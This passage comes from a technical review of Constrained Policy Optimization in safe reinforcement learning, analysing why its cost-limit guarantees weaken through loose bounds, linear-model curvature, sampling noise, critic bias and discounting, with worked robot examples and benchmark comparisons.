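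Discounting with γ = 0.995 would lower both the predicted and the true cost by about 4%, and the new policy would still exceed the limit. Proposition 2 holds here, but its bound is too loose to be of much use. The worst state is the tenth marker, where the expected cost advantage is 0.14 × 512, or about 72. The bound therefore allows an excess of about 400,000, although the actual excess is about 1.2 and no episode can cost more than 1,024.

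### Where the size of the problem enters

The bound in Proposition 2 has no term for the number of states, actions or parameters, because its proof compares action probabilities without listing the states. Dividing a floor into smaller squares adds states but does not by itself loosen the bound. Adding controls does not directly loosen it either, because a single KL limit applies to all the controls together.

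Larger problems can still have a larger ε. ε is a maximum over every state, including those the old policy almost never visits, while the KL limit is on an average that gives those states little weight. On the ledge, suppose an update keeps the policy the same at the first seven markers and makes the robot always continue at the last three. The KL divergence is 0.69 at each of those three, but the old policy reaches them so rarely that the average over its decisions is only about 0.005. The surrogate cost is 4 and the true cost is 8, so with a cost limit of 4, this update would satisfy both of CPO's constraints and incur twice the permitted cost.

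The horizon, 1/(1−γ), matters most because it is squared in the bound. A longer horizon can also increase ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a single mistake may lead to unsafe steps for the rest of the episode, so ε can be as large as 200 when γ = 0.995.

The bound still grows with the square of the horizon when there is no discounting. For episodes of T steps, the same three steps of the proof give an excess of √(2δ) T(T−1) ε. For δ = 0.01, that is about 30ε for the 15-step apple-gathering task and about 141,000ε for the humanoid's 1,000-step episodes. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that classical bounds, which grow with T², are vacuous on long tasks. *e-COP* (2024) derives a separate formula for the difference between two policies in episodes of fixed length. In such episodes the best action can depend on how many steps remain,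 so a policy that doesn't take the remaining steps into account may be far from optimal.

### Bounds that use mixing instead of the horizon

The factor 1/(1−γ) in the second step of the proof comes from assuming that one different action can change everything that follows, but the effect often fades. A robot that takes a wrong turn may soon be back on its usual route, and its later states then depend little on the mistake. Markov chains in which the influence of past states fades quickly are said to *mix* fast.

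*Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) uses this to replace 1/(1−γ) with an *ergodicity coefficient*, which measures how much a small disturbance can change the new policy's long-run distribution of states. The work was motivated by the fact that TRPO and related algorithms perform best with discount factors close to 1, where the older bounds become too loose to be useful.

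For example, suppose a robot moves between a hazard and safe floor, switching in either direction with probability 0.1 per step under the new policy. The chain's second eigenvalue is then λ₂ = 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. With γ = 0.995, the coefficient is 1/(1 − γλ₂), or about 4.9, instead of 200, and the allowed excess at δ = 0.01 falls from 5,600ε to about 138ε. If the robot switched with probability 0.001, the coefficient would be 143, which is little better than 200.

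Dai and Gluzman prove that no smaller coefficient works in this step for every possible old policy. Their result assumes finitely many states and a *unichain* problem, in which each policy has only one set of states that it keeps returning to, so it does not cover a robot that can get permanently stuck in either of two places. A learning robot also does not know its transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate the coefficient. Dai and Gluzman give upper limits for the coefficient, but one of them grows with the number of states, which brings back the dependence on size that Proposition 2 avoids.

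Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, apply a similar idea to limits on the long-run average cost per step. CPO's bound is useless for that problem because it goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. In his thesis, Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, explains that discounting implicitly controls how far the visited states can shift, and that the average-cost setting has no such control. ACPO's bound is

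J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2(δ + V)) σ ε

where J_C and d are now costs per step. V is the square of the current policy's violation, so the bound also covers updates that start above the limit, though its proof for that case relies on approximations for small violations. The factor σ is the largest value of 1/√(1−λ) over the chain's eigenvalues λ other than 1. The theory assumes that under every policy the robot can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage.

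The constant σ is too small for chains that mix slowly. Suppose the robot has the same two actions in the hazard and on the safe floor. The first moves it to the other place with probability 0.01, and the second with probability 0.99. The old policy always takes the first action and spends half its time in the hazard. A new policy differs only in the hazard, where it takes the second action about 1% of the time. This doubles the chance of leaving to 0.02 and reduces the share of time in the hazard from one half to one third. The total variation between the two policies' state distributions is therefore 0.167, but the limit from ACPO's lemma is only 0.036. The lemma multiplies the change in the policy by at most 1/√0.02, or about 7. Dai and Gluzman's coefficient for the new policy is 1/0.03, or about 33, which gives a valid limit of 0.17.

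This flaw affects the stated guarantee, not the algorithm's measured performance. Agnihotri and colleagues report that in the apple-gathering task with the point mass, ACPO earned an average reward 52.5% higher than CPO's without violating the constraint more. They also report that ACPO violated constraints more in their two largest tasks, which have 71 and 96 state variables.

Constrained update projection (CUP) is a related algorithm that improves the policy and then moves it back towards the feasible set. The first version of *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) claimed a bound tighter than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1−γ). The slow-switching robot is a counterexample to this too. With γ = 0.995, a cost of 1 per step in the hazard and an equal chance of starting in either place, the old policy's cost is 100. The surrogate predicts a cost of 60 for the new policy, but the true cost is about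 71. The error of about 11 is within the 162 that CPO's bound allows, but exceeds the 2.4 that the claimed bound allows.

The published version, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), no longer contains the claim. Its bound extends CPO's to *generalized advantage estimation*, a common method that blends short-term and long-term estimates of an advantage according to a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the bound is the same as CPO's, but for larger λ it also depends on the number of states. With γ = 0.995, λ = 0.95 and the other terms equal, it is tighter than CPO's for problems with up to 21 states and looser for problems with more. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, which makes the bound infinite.

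## When does the linear model of cost mislead the update?

In CPO's convex subproblem, cost changes in proportion to the step. The true cost is a nonlinear function of the step, so the predicted cost can be wrong even when unlimited data make every gradient and average exact.

### How large the error can be

Let M be the matrix of second derivatives of expected cost with respect to the policy parameters. A step x changes the cost by approximately

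b·x + ½xᵀMx

and the linear model leaves out the second term. The trust region keeps ½xᵀHx at or below δ. Within it, the omitted term can be at most

δ × (largest eigenvalue of H⁻¹M)

if that eigenvalue is positive. The eigenvalue is the highest value of xᵀMx / xᵀHx in any direction. It measures how sharply cost bends relative to how fast the action probabilities change, and *relative curvature* is a convenient name for it. Third-order and higher terms can add to the error. Taylor's theorem covers them too if M is taken at the point in the trust region where the relative curvature is highest.

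Suppose the cost in the two-parameter example has an extra term ½·100·|x|². H is the identity matrix, so the relative curvature is 100 in every direction, and the linear model's error at the edge of the trust region is 0.01 × 100 = 1. From a slack of −0.5, CPO takes the step (0.132, 0.05) and predicts that cost will rise by 0.5, exactly to the limit, but it rises by 1.5. Even from a slack of −2, where CPO treats the whole trust region as safe, the policy ends 0.13 over its limit.

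A smaller trust region size δ makes the linear model more accurate, because the linear part of the change in cost shrinks with √δ and the curved part with δ. Achiam and colleagues rely on this when they describe the linear model as accurate for small steps, but they do not say how small δ must be.

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Splitting one parameter into two that have the same effect leaves the relative curvature unchanged. Extra parameters matter when they let the policy change in new ways. On the ledge with ten markers, a policy with a single parameter for the probability of continuing has a relative curvature of 90. With a separate parameter for each marker, the relative curvature rises to about 880 in the direction of the earlier update that changed only the last three parameters. A longer task can also raise the relative curvature without new parameters. With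 30 markers and the same initial expected cost, the single-parameter policy would have a relative curvature of 870.

### What the line search can and cannot catch

The line search recalculates the surrogate cost without the linear approximation. The surrogate is usually curved too, because a network's action probabilities are not linear in its parameters. If all the curvature in the example comes from the surrogate, the line search detects the rise of 1.5 and shortens the step. At half the length, the linear and curved parts each add 0.25, and the total rise of 0.5 is within the limit.

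The shorter step gains 0.30 in reward instead of the predicted 0.60. Little of that loss is avoidable, since the best step that keeps the curved cost within its limit, (0.085, 0.013), gains only 0.31. OmniSafe's line search, which multiplies the step by 0.8 at each try, would stop at 41% of the original length and gain 0.24.

The line search misses curvature that comes from a change in the states the robot visits. The surrogate leaves out this part of the true cost change:

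Σ (w′(s) − w(s)) Ā(s) / (1−γ)

For small steps, both the shift in state shares and the average advantage Ā(s) grow in proportion to the step, so their product grows with the square of the step. The surrogate keeps the old shares w(s), so it omits this product at every step length the line search tries. If the example's curvature came from this source, the check would show a rise of 0.5 and the line search would accept the full step. In the ledge example, all the curvature comes from this source, because the surrogate is exactly linear in the probabilities of continuing. The state-shift bound behind Proposition 2 covers this error, but very loosely.

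This kind of error can also persist from one update to the next without growing. After the first update, the next batch shows that the policy is 1 unit over its limit, and CPO computes a step intended to return it to the limit. If the relative curvature is still 100 and the step again goes to the edge of the trust region, the new policy also ends 1 unit over. Setting the limit 1 unit lower in the subproblem would remove the excess, but a designer would have to know the curvature to choose that margin.

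### Errors in the trust region and the solver

The quadratic model of KL divergence causes less trouble than the linear model of cost. For a Gaussian policy, it is exact for shifts in the mean but not for changes in the standard deviation. Raising the standard deviation by about 10.5% gives a KL divergence of 0.0107, while the quadratic model predicts 0.0100. The line search can fully correct this error because the KL limit applies to an average over the old policy's states, which the batch already contains.

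Achiam and colleagues also assume that H is *positive definite*, which means that every parameter change alters the action probabilities at some visited state. If two parameters have the same effect, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged, so H is not positive definite and has no inverse. Implementations commonly use *damping*, which replaces H with H + ηI, where η is a small number and I is the identity matrix.

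The damped trust region lies inside the original one, so damping cannot break the KL limit. It mostly shortens steps in directions where H is small. With η = 0.1, the largest permitted step shrinks by 70% in a direction where H is 0.01, but by only about 5% where H is 1. Directions with small H often have high relative curvature, so damping can also reduce the error in the linear cost model. However, it slows recovery, because each update can remove less excess cost.

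Stopping the conjugate gradient method early also slows recovery and can point the step in the wrong direction. Suppose H is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100, and b = (1, 1). The exact value of H⁻¹b is (1, 0.01), but one iteration gives about (0.02, 0.02). At δ = 0.01, a recovery step lowers the predicted cost by 0.142 along the exact direction and by 0.028 along the approximate one. A second iteration would give the exact answer here. With thousands of parameters and ten iterations, the remaining error depends largely on how widely the eigenvalues of H are spread. The line search cannot correct this error because it changes only the length of the step.

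### Empty subproblems and several limits

The linear model can also be wrong about whether any safe step exists. With the extra curvature of 100, no step in the two-parameter example lowers the cost by more than 0.5, so a policy 1 unit over its limit cannot get back within the limit in one update. The subproblem still has a solution, (0.1, −0.1), but the curvature cancels the whole predicted decrease, so CPO gives up some reward while the policy stays 1 unit over.

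When the curvature is negative, the linear model instead underestimates how much a step can lower the cost. If the extra term is −½·100·|x|², a policy 2 units over its limit could get back within the limit, because a step in the recovery direction lowers the cost by 2.41. The linear model predicts a drop of only 1.41, so CPO's subproblem has no feasible solution and CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out that their own convex approximation can also be infeasible when the original problem is feasible. In that case, their algorithm looks for the solution that exceeds the limit by the least.

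Several cost limits can conflict. Suppose two costs have gradients (0, 10) and (0, −10), and the policy is 0.5 over both limits. Correcting either cost alone requires changing the second parameter by 0.05, well inside the trust region. But the two corrections have opposite signs, so the subproblem has no feasible solution, and CPO's recovery step for one cost would raise the other. Leaving the second parameter unchanged minimizes the larger of the two excesses, which is then 0.5.

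Achiam and colleagues use only one cost limit in each experiment. Each additional cost has its own curvature matrix M, and a step is safe only if it stays within every cost's limit once that curvature is included.

### Theory on the gap

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) object in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no theory shows how CPO's original problem differs from its convex approximation. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection in almost the same words in their paper on CUP. Long Yang co-wrote both papers, so the objections are not independent.

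The eigenvalue bound resolves the objection in principle, but using it requires M. A program could estimate the surrogate's part of M with matrix-vector products like those CPO already computes for H. The part due to changing states is harder to estimate because it depends on which states the new policy will visit. A researcher could measure the total error afterwards by comparing the cost predicted for each update with the average cost of the next batch, if the batch is large enough.

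Later methods mostly avoid the linear model instead of measuring its error. CUP removes the linear approximation by optimising the surrogate directly with ordinary gradient steps, but the surrogate still uses states visited by the old policy.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) first ignores the network and solves for the action probabilities directly. The surrogates are linear in those probabilities and the KL limit is convex, so this version of the update is a convex problem without any approximation. Its solution multiplies each old probability by exp((A − νA_C)/λ) and rescales them to sum to 1. If the old policy is feasible, the solution satisfies CPO's worst-case cost bound. The algorithm must then fit a network to this solution, and the bound does not cover the fitting error.

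Yu and colleagues had already proved where their algorithm can settle in the long run. It adds a quadratic term τ|x|² to the linear models of reward and cost, averages these models over successive updates, and moves part of the way to the solution. Any point at which the policies settle is almost surely a *stationary point* of the original problem, where no small change gives a first-order improvement within the limit. The proof holds for any positive τ, although τ = 50 would match the curvature in the two-parameter example exactly. It requires smooth costs, a feasible starting policy or an extra assumption, and step sizes that shrink towards zero. CPO's δ stayed at 0.01 throughout training, so its curvature error need not vanish.

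Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a linear controller with 15 state variables and 8 controls, which has 120 parameters. The controller started over the limit and met it after about 100 updates. Over 50 runs, the algorithm took about 600 updates on average to come within 0.02% of its best result, compared with about 5,500 for a Lagrangian method. Yu and colleagues state that the algorithm does not guarantee safety during training.

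### Linear and nonlinear safety layers

The nearest experimental test concerns a different linear model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a *safety layer* that corrects each action before the robot carries it out. A small network, trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions, predicts how a safety measurement will change in the next time step:

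next value ≈ current value + g(s)·a

The prediction can depend on the state s in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action a. The layer then replaces the proposed action with the closest one whose predicted value is within the limit. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and g is 0.1. An action of 1 would take it to 0.95, so the layer reduces the action to 0.5.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, and recorded no violations in ten training runs of each. They had also tried a nonlinear model, which also corrected unsafe actions, but they preferred the linear one because it has an exact formula when at most one limit is active. The nonlinear model needed a slow and sometimes unstable search for every action.

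Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, compared this layer with one that uses a learned nonlinear cost function. Both layers sat on top of a policy trained with TRPO. These are the final results for reaching goals among eight hazards, averaged over two runs:

| Robot | Controls | Own sensor readings | Cost, no layer | Cost, linear | Cost, nonlinear | Reward, linear | Reward, nonlinear |
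|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 20 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 17.4 |
| Arm3 (three-joint arm) | 3 | 67 | 23.9 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Ant | 8 | 36 | 8.0 | 46.0 | 9.2 | 24.1 | 59.2 |

The linear layer did well on the drone and the arm, but on the ant it was far worse than no layer. The number of controls fits these results better than the number of sensor readings, which is higher for the arm than for the ant. Among the nine robots tested on this task, the linear layer had a lower cost than no layer on all four with at most four controls, and a higher cost on all five with more. Some of those differences are small, though, and two runs are too few to confirm them.

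Zhao and colleagues attribute the ant's result to its highly nonlinear dynamics. That is plausible, but the linear layer also predicts one step ahead, while the nonlinear one estimates future cost over a longer period. This difference could matter for a robot that cannot stop or turn immediately. The linear layer also earned much less reward on the drone and the arm, so some of its low cost may come from the robots doing less.

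The comparison applies to CPO only by analogy. The safety layer's model is linear in the action and must be accurate for any correction the layer makes, however large. CPO's model is linear in the policy parameters, predicts average cost over whole episodes, and needs to be accurate only within a small trust region around the current policy.

A policy's randomness also smooths out sharp changes in cost. Suppose an episode consists of one decision, with a cost of 1 if a control exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. No linear function of the action can describe that jump, but under a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation, the expected cost is a smooth function of the mean, with a relative curvature of at most 0.24. At δ = 0.01, the second-order error is then at most 0.0024. Much larger errors arise when many decisions compound, as on the ledge, and comparing corrections action by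 action does not isolate that effect.

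## How do finite samples and learned value estimates weaken the constraint?

CPO estimates every gradient and average from one batch of episodes, with help from a *critic*, a neural network that predicts future cost. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples, and they attribute its overshoot partly to noisy estimates of the cost advantage. The ledge example shows that CPO can violate the constraint even with infinite samples. Noise adds further violations, and larger networks can make these worse.

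### How large the sampling error can be

CPO's estimate of the cost gradient is b + e, where b is the true gradient and e is the sampling error. For a step x, this error shifts the predicted change in cost by e·x, which is at most √(2δ · eᵀH⁻¹e) inside the trust region.

The size of e depends on how CPO computes the gradient. Each time step contributes v, the gradient of the action's log-probability, multiplied by the action's cost advantage. CPO averages these products and divides by 1−γ. Suppose that the N time steps are independent samples and that the squared advantages are unrelated to v. Since H is the average of vvᵀ, the noise then has the same shape as H: its covariance is about σ²H / (N(1−γ)²), where σ is the standard deviation of the cost advantages. For a policy with n parameters, the expected value of eᵀH⁻¹e is

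τ = σ²n / (N(1−γ)²)

and the worst misprediction is about

√(2δ) · σ · √(n/N) / (1−γ)

The table applies this formula to the networks and batches used by Achiam et al. and Ray et al. The Safety Gym rows include only the 65,536 weights between the two hidden layers and assume the γ and δ from the original CPO experiments. Doggo is Safety Gym's four-legged robot.

| Task | Parameters | Steps per batch | Episodes per batch | Worst misprediction | Cost limit |
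|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, circle | about 2,800 | 50,000 | 770–1,000 | 6.7σ | 5 |
| Ant, circle | about 4,500 | 100,000 | 200 | 6.0σ | 10 |
| Humanoid, circle | about 9,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 12σ | 10 |
| Safety Gym, Point and Car | over 65,536 | 30,000 | 30 | over 42σ | 25 |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | over 65,536 | 60,000 | 60 | over 30σ | 25 |

A σ of around 1 is plausible. If, at one time step in 20, the robot faces the earlier choice between driving through a hazard (cost advantage +6) and steering round it (−3), and its actions don't otherwise affect cost, then σ is about 0.95. A σ of that size would make the humanoid's worst misprediction about 11, which is more than its cost limit.

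For a step fixed in advance, the typical error would be only about 0.13σ. The factor √n appears because CPO computes its step from the noisy gradient, and so favours directions in which the noise lowers the estimated cost. The line search cannot detect this bias because it reuses the same batch. A fresh batch could reveal it, since the step would already be fixed when the new samples were drawn.

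Real errors can be well below the worst case. On the point-mass circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept the shaped cost almost exactly at its limit of 5. One possible reason is that many parameters barely affect the policy. With damping, a direction in which H has the value h counts as only h/(h+η) of a parameter. If 500 directions of the humanoid's network had an h far above η and the rest were negligible, the worst misprediction would fall to 2.8σ. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) gives some support for this explanation. In two widely used algorithms, it found that a few directions had much higher curvature than the rest and contained most of the gradient, but it measured the curvature of the training loss, which is described by a different matrix from H.

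The formula is too optimistic because it assumes independent samples. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out that the independent samples are complete episodes, and there are far fewer episodes than time steps. If correlations within episodes made the humanoid's 50,000 steps equivalent to 5,000 independent ones, the worst misprediction would rise from 12σ to 38σ.

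### How noise distorts the step

The quantity s = bᵀH⁻¹b measures the strength of the cost signal, and τ measures the strength of the noise in the same units. On average, CPO overestimates s by about τ.

In a recovery step, CPO therefore predicts a cost reduction of about √(2δ(s+τ)). The true reduction is the step's length along the true gradient, or about s·√(2δ/(s+τ)), because the noise is as likely to point with b as against it. Dividing one by the other shows that a recovery step delivers only

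s / (s + τ)

of its predicted reduction. Suppose the humanoid has σ = 1, so that τ is about 7,200, and that a recovery step with perfect data would lower cost by 5, so that s is 1,250. CPO predicts a reduction of 13 and achieves 1.9, about 15% of the prediction.

The inflated estimate also affects which kind of step CPO takes. If this humanoid is 10 units over its limit, CPO calculates that one update can bring it back within the limit, and selects the step with the best reward among those that appear to do so. With perfect data, it would calculate that no step in the trust region lowers cost by more than 5. Stopping the conjugate gradient method early has the opposite effect, but the two errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

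The true cost also exceeds the predicted cost after ordinary steps, by about ντ/λ if the noise in the reward gradient is unrelated to the noise in the cost gradient. Suppose the humanoid's reward gradient is as strong and as noisy as its cost gradient, and the true gradients have a correlation of 0.8 in the geometry set by H. If the policy is exactly at its limit, CPO's step is predicted to leave cost unchanged but raises it by about 1.3 on average. When the same actions tend to bring both reward and cost, the noise in the two gradients is also correlated, which removes part of this error.

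In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) avoid the exact formula for the step because they consider it numerically fragile when H is large or its eigenvalues differ widely. Instead, they compute a reward step and a cost step separately and blend them. The blend still depends on the predicted cost of each step, so sampling noise affects it too.

### Why extra controls are harmless by themselves

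Adding controls does not make the surrogate noisier at a fixed KL divergence. The surrogate weights each sampled action by the probability ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s), and its noise depends on how much that ratio varies. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviations, the average squared ratio is exp(ΣΔᵢ²/σᵢ²), where Δᵢ is the shift in control i and σᵢ is that control's standard deviation. The KL divergence is half of the sum in the exponent, and the average ratio is 1, so the variance of the ratio is

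exp(2·KL) − 1

At a KL divergence of 0.01, the variance is 0.020 whether there are 2 controls or 100, because each control must move less when there are more of them. If ten controls each shifted by 0.14 standard deviations, the most the limit allows for a single control, the KL divergence would be 0.1 and the variance 0.22.

Each extra control adds only 34 parameters to CPO's networks (32 weights, a bias and a standard deviation). The humanoid's policy has about 6,200 more parameters than the point mass's. Its eight extra controls account for 272 of these, and almost all the rest connect its 93 extra observations to the first layer. By this argument, the humanoid's larger sampling error comes from its extra observations, not its extra controls.

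### Measurements of gradient quality

Ilyas and colleagues measured how accurate policy gradient estimates are in TRPO and in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. They computed a reference gradient from ten million state-action pairs and used cosine similarity to compare it with estimates from smaller batches. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Estimates from 2,000 pairs, a standard batch size at the time, correlated poorly with the reference, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The correlation was worse for a humanoid than for simpler robots, and it declined as training went on.

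CPO's batches in the table are 15 to 50 times larger, which reduces τ by the same factor. The robots in the study also kept improving despite their poor gradients, because a step only weakly aligned with the true gradient still raises reward on average, and many small gains add up. Meeting a cost limit is harder because CPO has to predict how much the cost will change, as well as whether it will rise or fall.

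Late in training, steps that raised the surrogate reward often lowered the true reward. TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely with batches several orders of magnitude larger, so sampling error probably caused much of the mismatch.

In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) derived, without sampling, exact noise levels for REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, in systems with linear or polynomial dynamics. They defined the noise level as the variance of the estimated gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In a linear problem with one time step and small action noise, this ratio grows in proportion to the variance of the starting state divided by the variance of the action noise. Halving the standard deviation of the action noise therefore makes the ratio about four times as large.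 Over many steps, the ratio can grow exponentially with episode length if the controlled system is unstable.

Han and Yang also found that the ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, partly because the true gradient shrinks to zero there. That reason may not apply to CPO, because when a cost limit is active, the best policy balances the reward gradient against the cost gradient, and neither has to be zero. But policies often become less random during training, which would make CPO's estimates noisier too.

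Gradient quality affects learning in general. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) cites 2008 experiments by Roberts and Tedrake in which the signal-to-noise ratio tracked learning performance for a fixed number of evaluations. Gradient quality also depends heavily on the estimator. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) compared REINFORCE with a method that differentiates through the simulator. Across 10,080 parameter settings, the second method's gradients were consistently closer to the true direction, even though it used one simulated run per estimate and REINFORCE used 1,000.

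### Why larger robots needed a different advantage estimate

CPO estimates cost advantages with generalized advantage estimation, in which a weight of 1 counts all later costs in an episode and lower weights rely more on the critic. Achiam and colleagues report in their appendix that the weight made no difference for the point mass, but that their higher-dimensional robots needed a weight below 1 because at 1, CPO substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and settled on 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

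The scaling argument would explain this pattern. If the critic is accurate and chance events at each time step add an independent error with standard deviation u, then for γ = 0.995 and long episodes, the noise in the advantage estimate is about 10u at a weight of 1, 2.5u at 0.92 and 1.2u at 0.5. Most of the reduction comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.92, which fits the finding that 0.92 was almost as good as 0.5. The noise raises σ and therefore τ, which makes the cost gradient look longer than it is. The point mass's episodes last at most 65 steps, so less noise can build up.

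### Bias in the critic

A low weight reduces noise but makes the advantage estimate depend more on the critic. At 0.5, the estimate effectively uses about two sampled steps before relying on the critic's prediction, so the critic has to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues found that on a walking task the value network fitted its training targets well, but its predictions were about 50% off the true values.

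Cost critics may also err consistently in one direction. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' predictions for CPO and a Lagrangian method with true costs, which they computed by averaging 1,000 episodes. Both critics consistently predicted costs that were too low.

One explanation for why the critic underestimates costs is that learning selects low estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two estimates is 4 in three cases out of four, so it averages 4.5. A method that always uses the lower estimate will therefore underestimate costs, and the error will spread to its estimates for earlier states.

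This explanation fits methods such as Q-learning, which take that minimum explicitly, better than it fits CPO, whose critic learns from the costs that the current policy incurs. The bias can still enter when an update shifts the policy toward actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, but Gao and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence than their derivation.

Errors in the critic are dangerous when its cost predictions are too low mainly in risky states. In the hazard example, driving straight on leads to 10 units of cost, compared with an average of 4. If the critic predicts only 6 after that action, a one-step estimate of the action's cost advantage falls from +6 to +2. A critic that is too low by the same amount everywhere does little harm, because the error almost cancels when CPO subtracts one state's value from another's. The critic also doesn't affect the slack c, which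 CPO computes from sampled episodes.

Gao and colleagues' correction, MICE, stores unsafe states from the previous policy's episodes and adds an extra cost when the robot enters a similar state. In their experiments, this brought the critic's error close to zero and reduced violations. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant, the policies earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This is consistent with the point that raising every estimate equally does not help.

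*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that when learning from stored data, a reward critic can be wrong about the amounts as long as it ranks actions correctly, but a cost critic that estimates too low can lead to an unsafe policy. The paper proposes training several cost critics and using their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation as the cost estimate. This adds caution where the critics disagree, but it leaves fewer policies to choose from and cannot correct an error that all the critics share.

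### When costs are rare

Rare accidents make even the average cost hard to estimate. Suppose one episode in 100 has a cost of 1,000 and the others have none. The true average is 10, which is within a limit of 25. About 74% of batches of 30 episodes contain no accident, so CPO estimates a cost of 0. A batch with one accident gives an average of 33, and CPO then tries to reduce the cost of a policy that already meets the limit.

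A batch without accidents also contains no new information about which actions cause them. Two papers on training language models describe the same problem for rewards. *SPEED-RL* (2025) notes that the policy gradient for a question is zero if the model always fails or always succeeds. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient from G samples is at most √G times the standard deviation of the outcome, divided by the noise level. For an accident with a small probability p, that standard deviation is about √p. If accidents become 100 times rarer and the noise stays the same, keeping this upper limit the same requires 100 times as many episodes.

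This problem was less severe in Achiam and colleagues' tasks. In the apple-gathering task, the point mass's batch had more than 3,000 episodes, so at the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode it would contain about 330 bombs. The ant's batch had 200 episodes and a limit of 0.2, so it would contain about 40. Most of the tasks also used cost shaping, which Ray and colleagues left out, so their version of CPO learned from the raw costs.

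### Discounted estimates and finite episodes

CPO's estimates are discounted, but most benchmarks set undiscounted limits, and more data would not correct this mismatch. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that it can push updates in the wrong direction.

Suppose an update removes 5 unsafe steps from the start of a 1,000-step episode and adds 10 at the end. With γ = 0.995, the discounted cost falls by about 4.9, while the undiscounted cost rises by 5. Code that gives every time step in the batch equal weight, as OmniSafe's does, avoids this error but still undercounts delayed effects. If an action causes 10 unsafe steps 400 steps later, those steps add only about 1.3 to the action's cost advantage. A critic that doesn't receive the time step as input also gives the same cost estimate for a robot near a hazard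 whether 900 steps remain or 9.

Dai and colleagues measured the resulting error relative to the true change in cost. The relative error of the advantage-based estimate exceeded 1 even in a simple task where cost depends only on the robot's position along a line. Always predicting no change in cost would give a relative error of exactly 1, so the estimate was less accurate than that.

Their algorithm, constrained gradient-based policy optimization (CGPO), calculates the cost gradient by differentiating through the simulated episode. Its critic also receives the current time step. CGPO then solves almost the same convex subproblem as CPO, with ordinary distance between parameters in place of KL divergence, and it shrinks the trust region when its predictions prove unreliable. Dai and colleagues counted how often updates in safety-critical regions violated the limit:

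| Task | CPO | CGPO |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Ant | 24.6% | 6.4% |

On a fourth task, with a running robot called HalfCheetah, CPO never found the best feasible policy, and CGPO's rate was 7.3%. These results suggest that a convex subproblem can control cost much better when its inputs are accurate. They don't isolate the effect of discounting, because CGPO also has less noisy gradients and an adaptive trust region.

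CGPO needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model in its place. Its prediction errors were larger on HalfCheetah, whose simulated physics is harder to differentiate. A robot learning in the real world has no such simulator, so it would have to use a learned model, whose errors would affect the cost gradient.

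## Does CPO break its limits more on complex robots?

Complex robots usually have more sensor readings, more policy parameters and longer episodes, each of which can make CPO's cost predictions less accurate. Three studies have tested CPO on robots of very different sizes. CPO stayed close to its limits in the first study and broke nearly all of them in the second. In the third, it made little difference to constraint costs for several complex robots but roughly halved them for another.

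### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass with 9 state variables, an ant with 32 and a humanoid with 102. All three attempted the circle task, in which the most rewarding path leaves the safe strip. The point mass and the ant also gathered apples among eight bombs. They trained each method five times per task with the point mass and ten times with the other robots. Ordinary TRPO broke the limits, which confirmed that reward and safety were in conflict.

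CPO kept approximately to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, including the one with the humanoid. On both point-mass tasks, its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The baseline, a Lagrangian method called primal-dual optimization in the paper, usually ended with a policy that met the limit but often overshot or undershot it during training.

The learning curves are averages over several runs, so a curve at the limit could include runs well above it. Most of the curves also show the shaped cost instead of the true one. The exception is the point mass's gathering task, where CPO did very well on the true cost, but short episodes and large batches also made CPO's estimates easiest on that task.

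### The opposite result in Safety Gym

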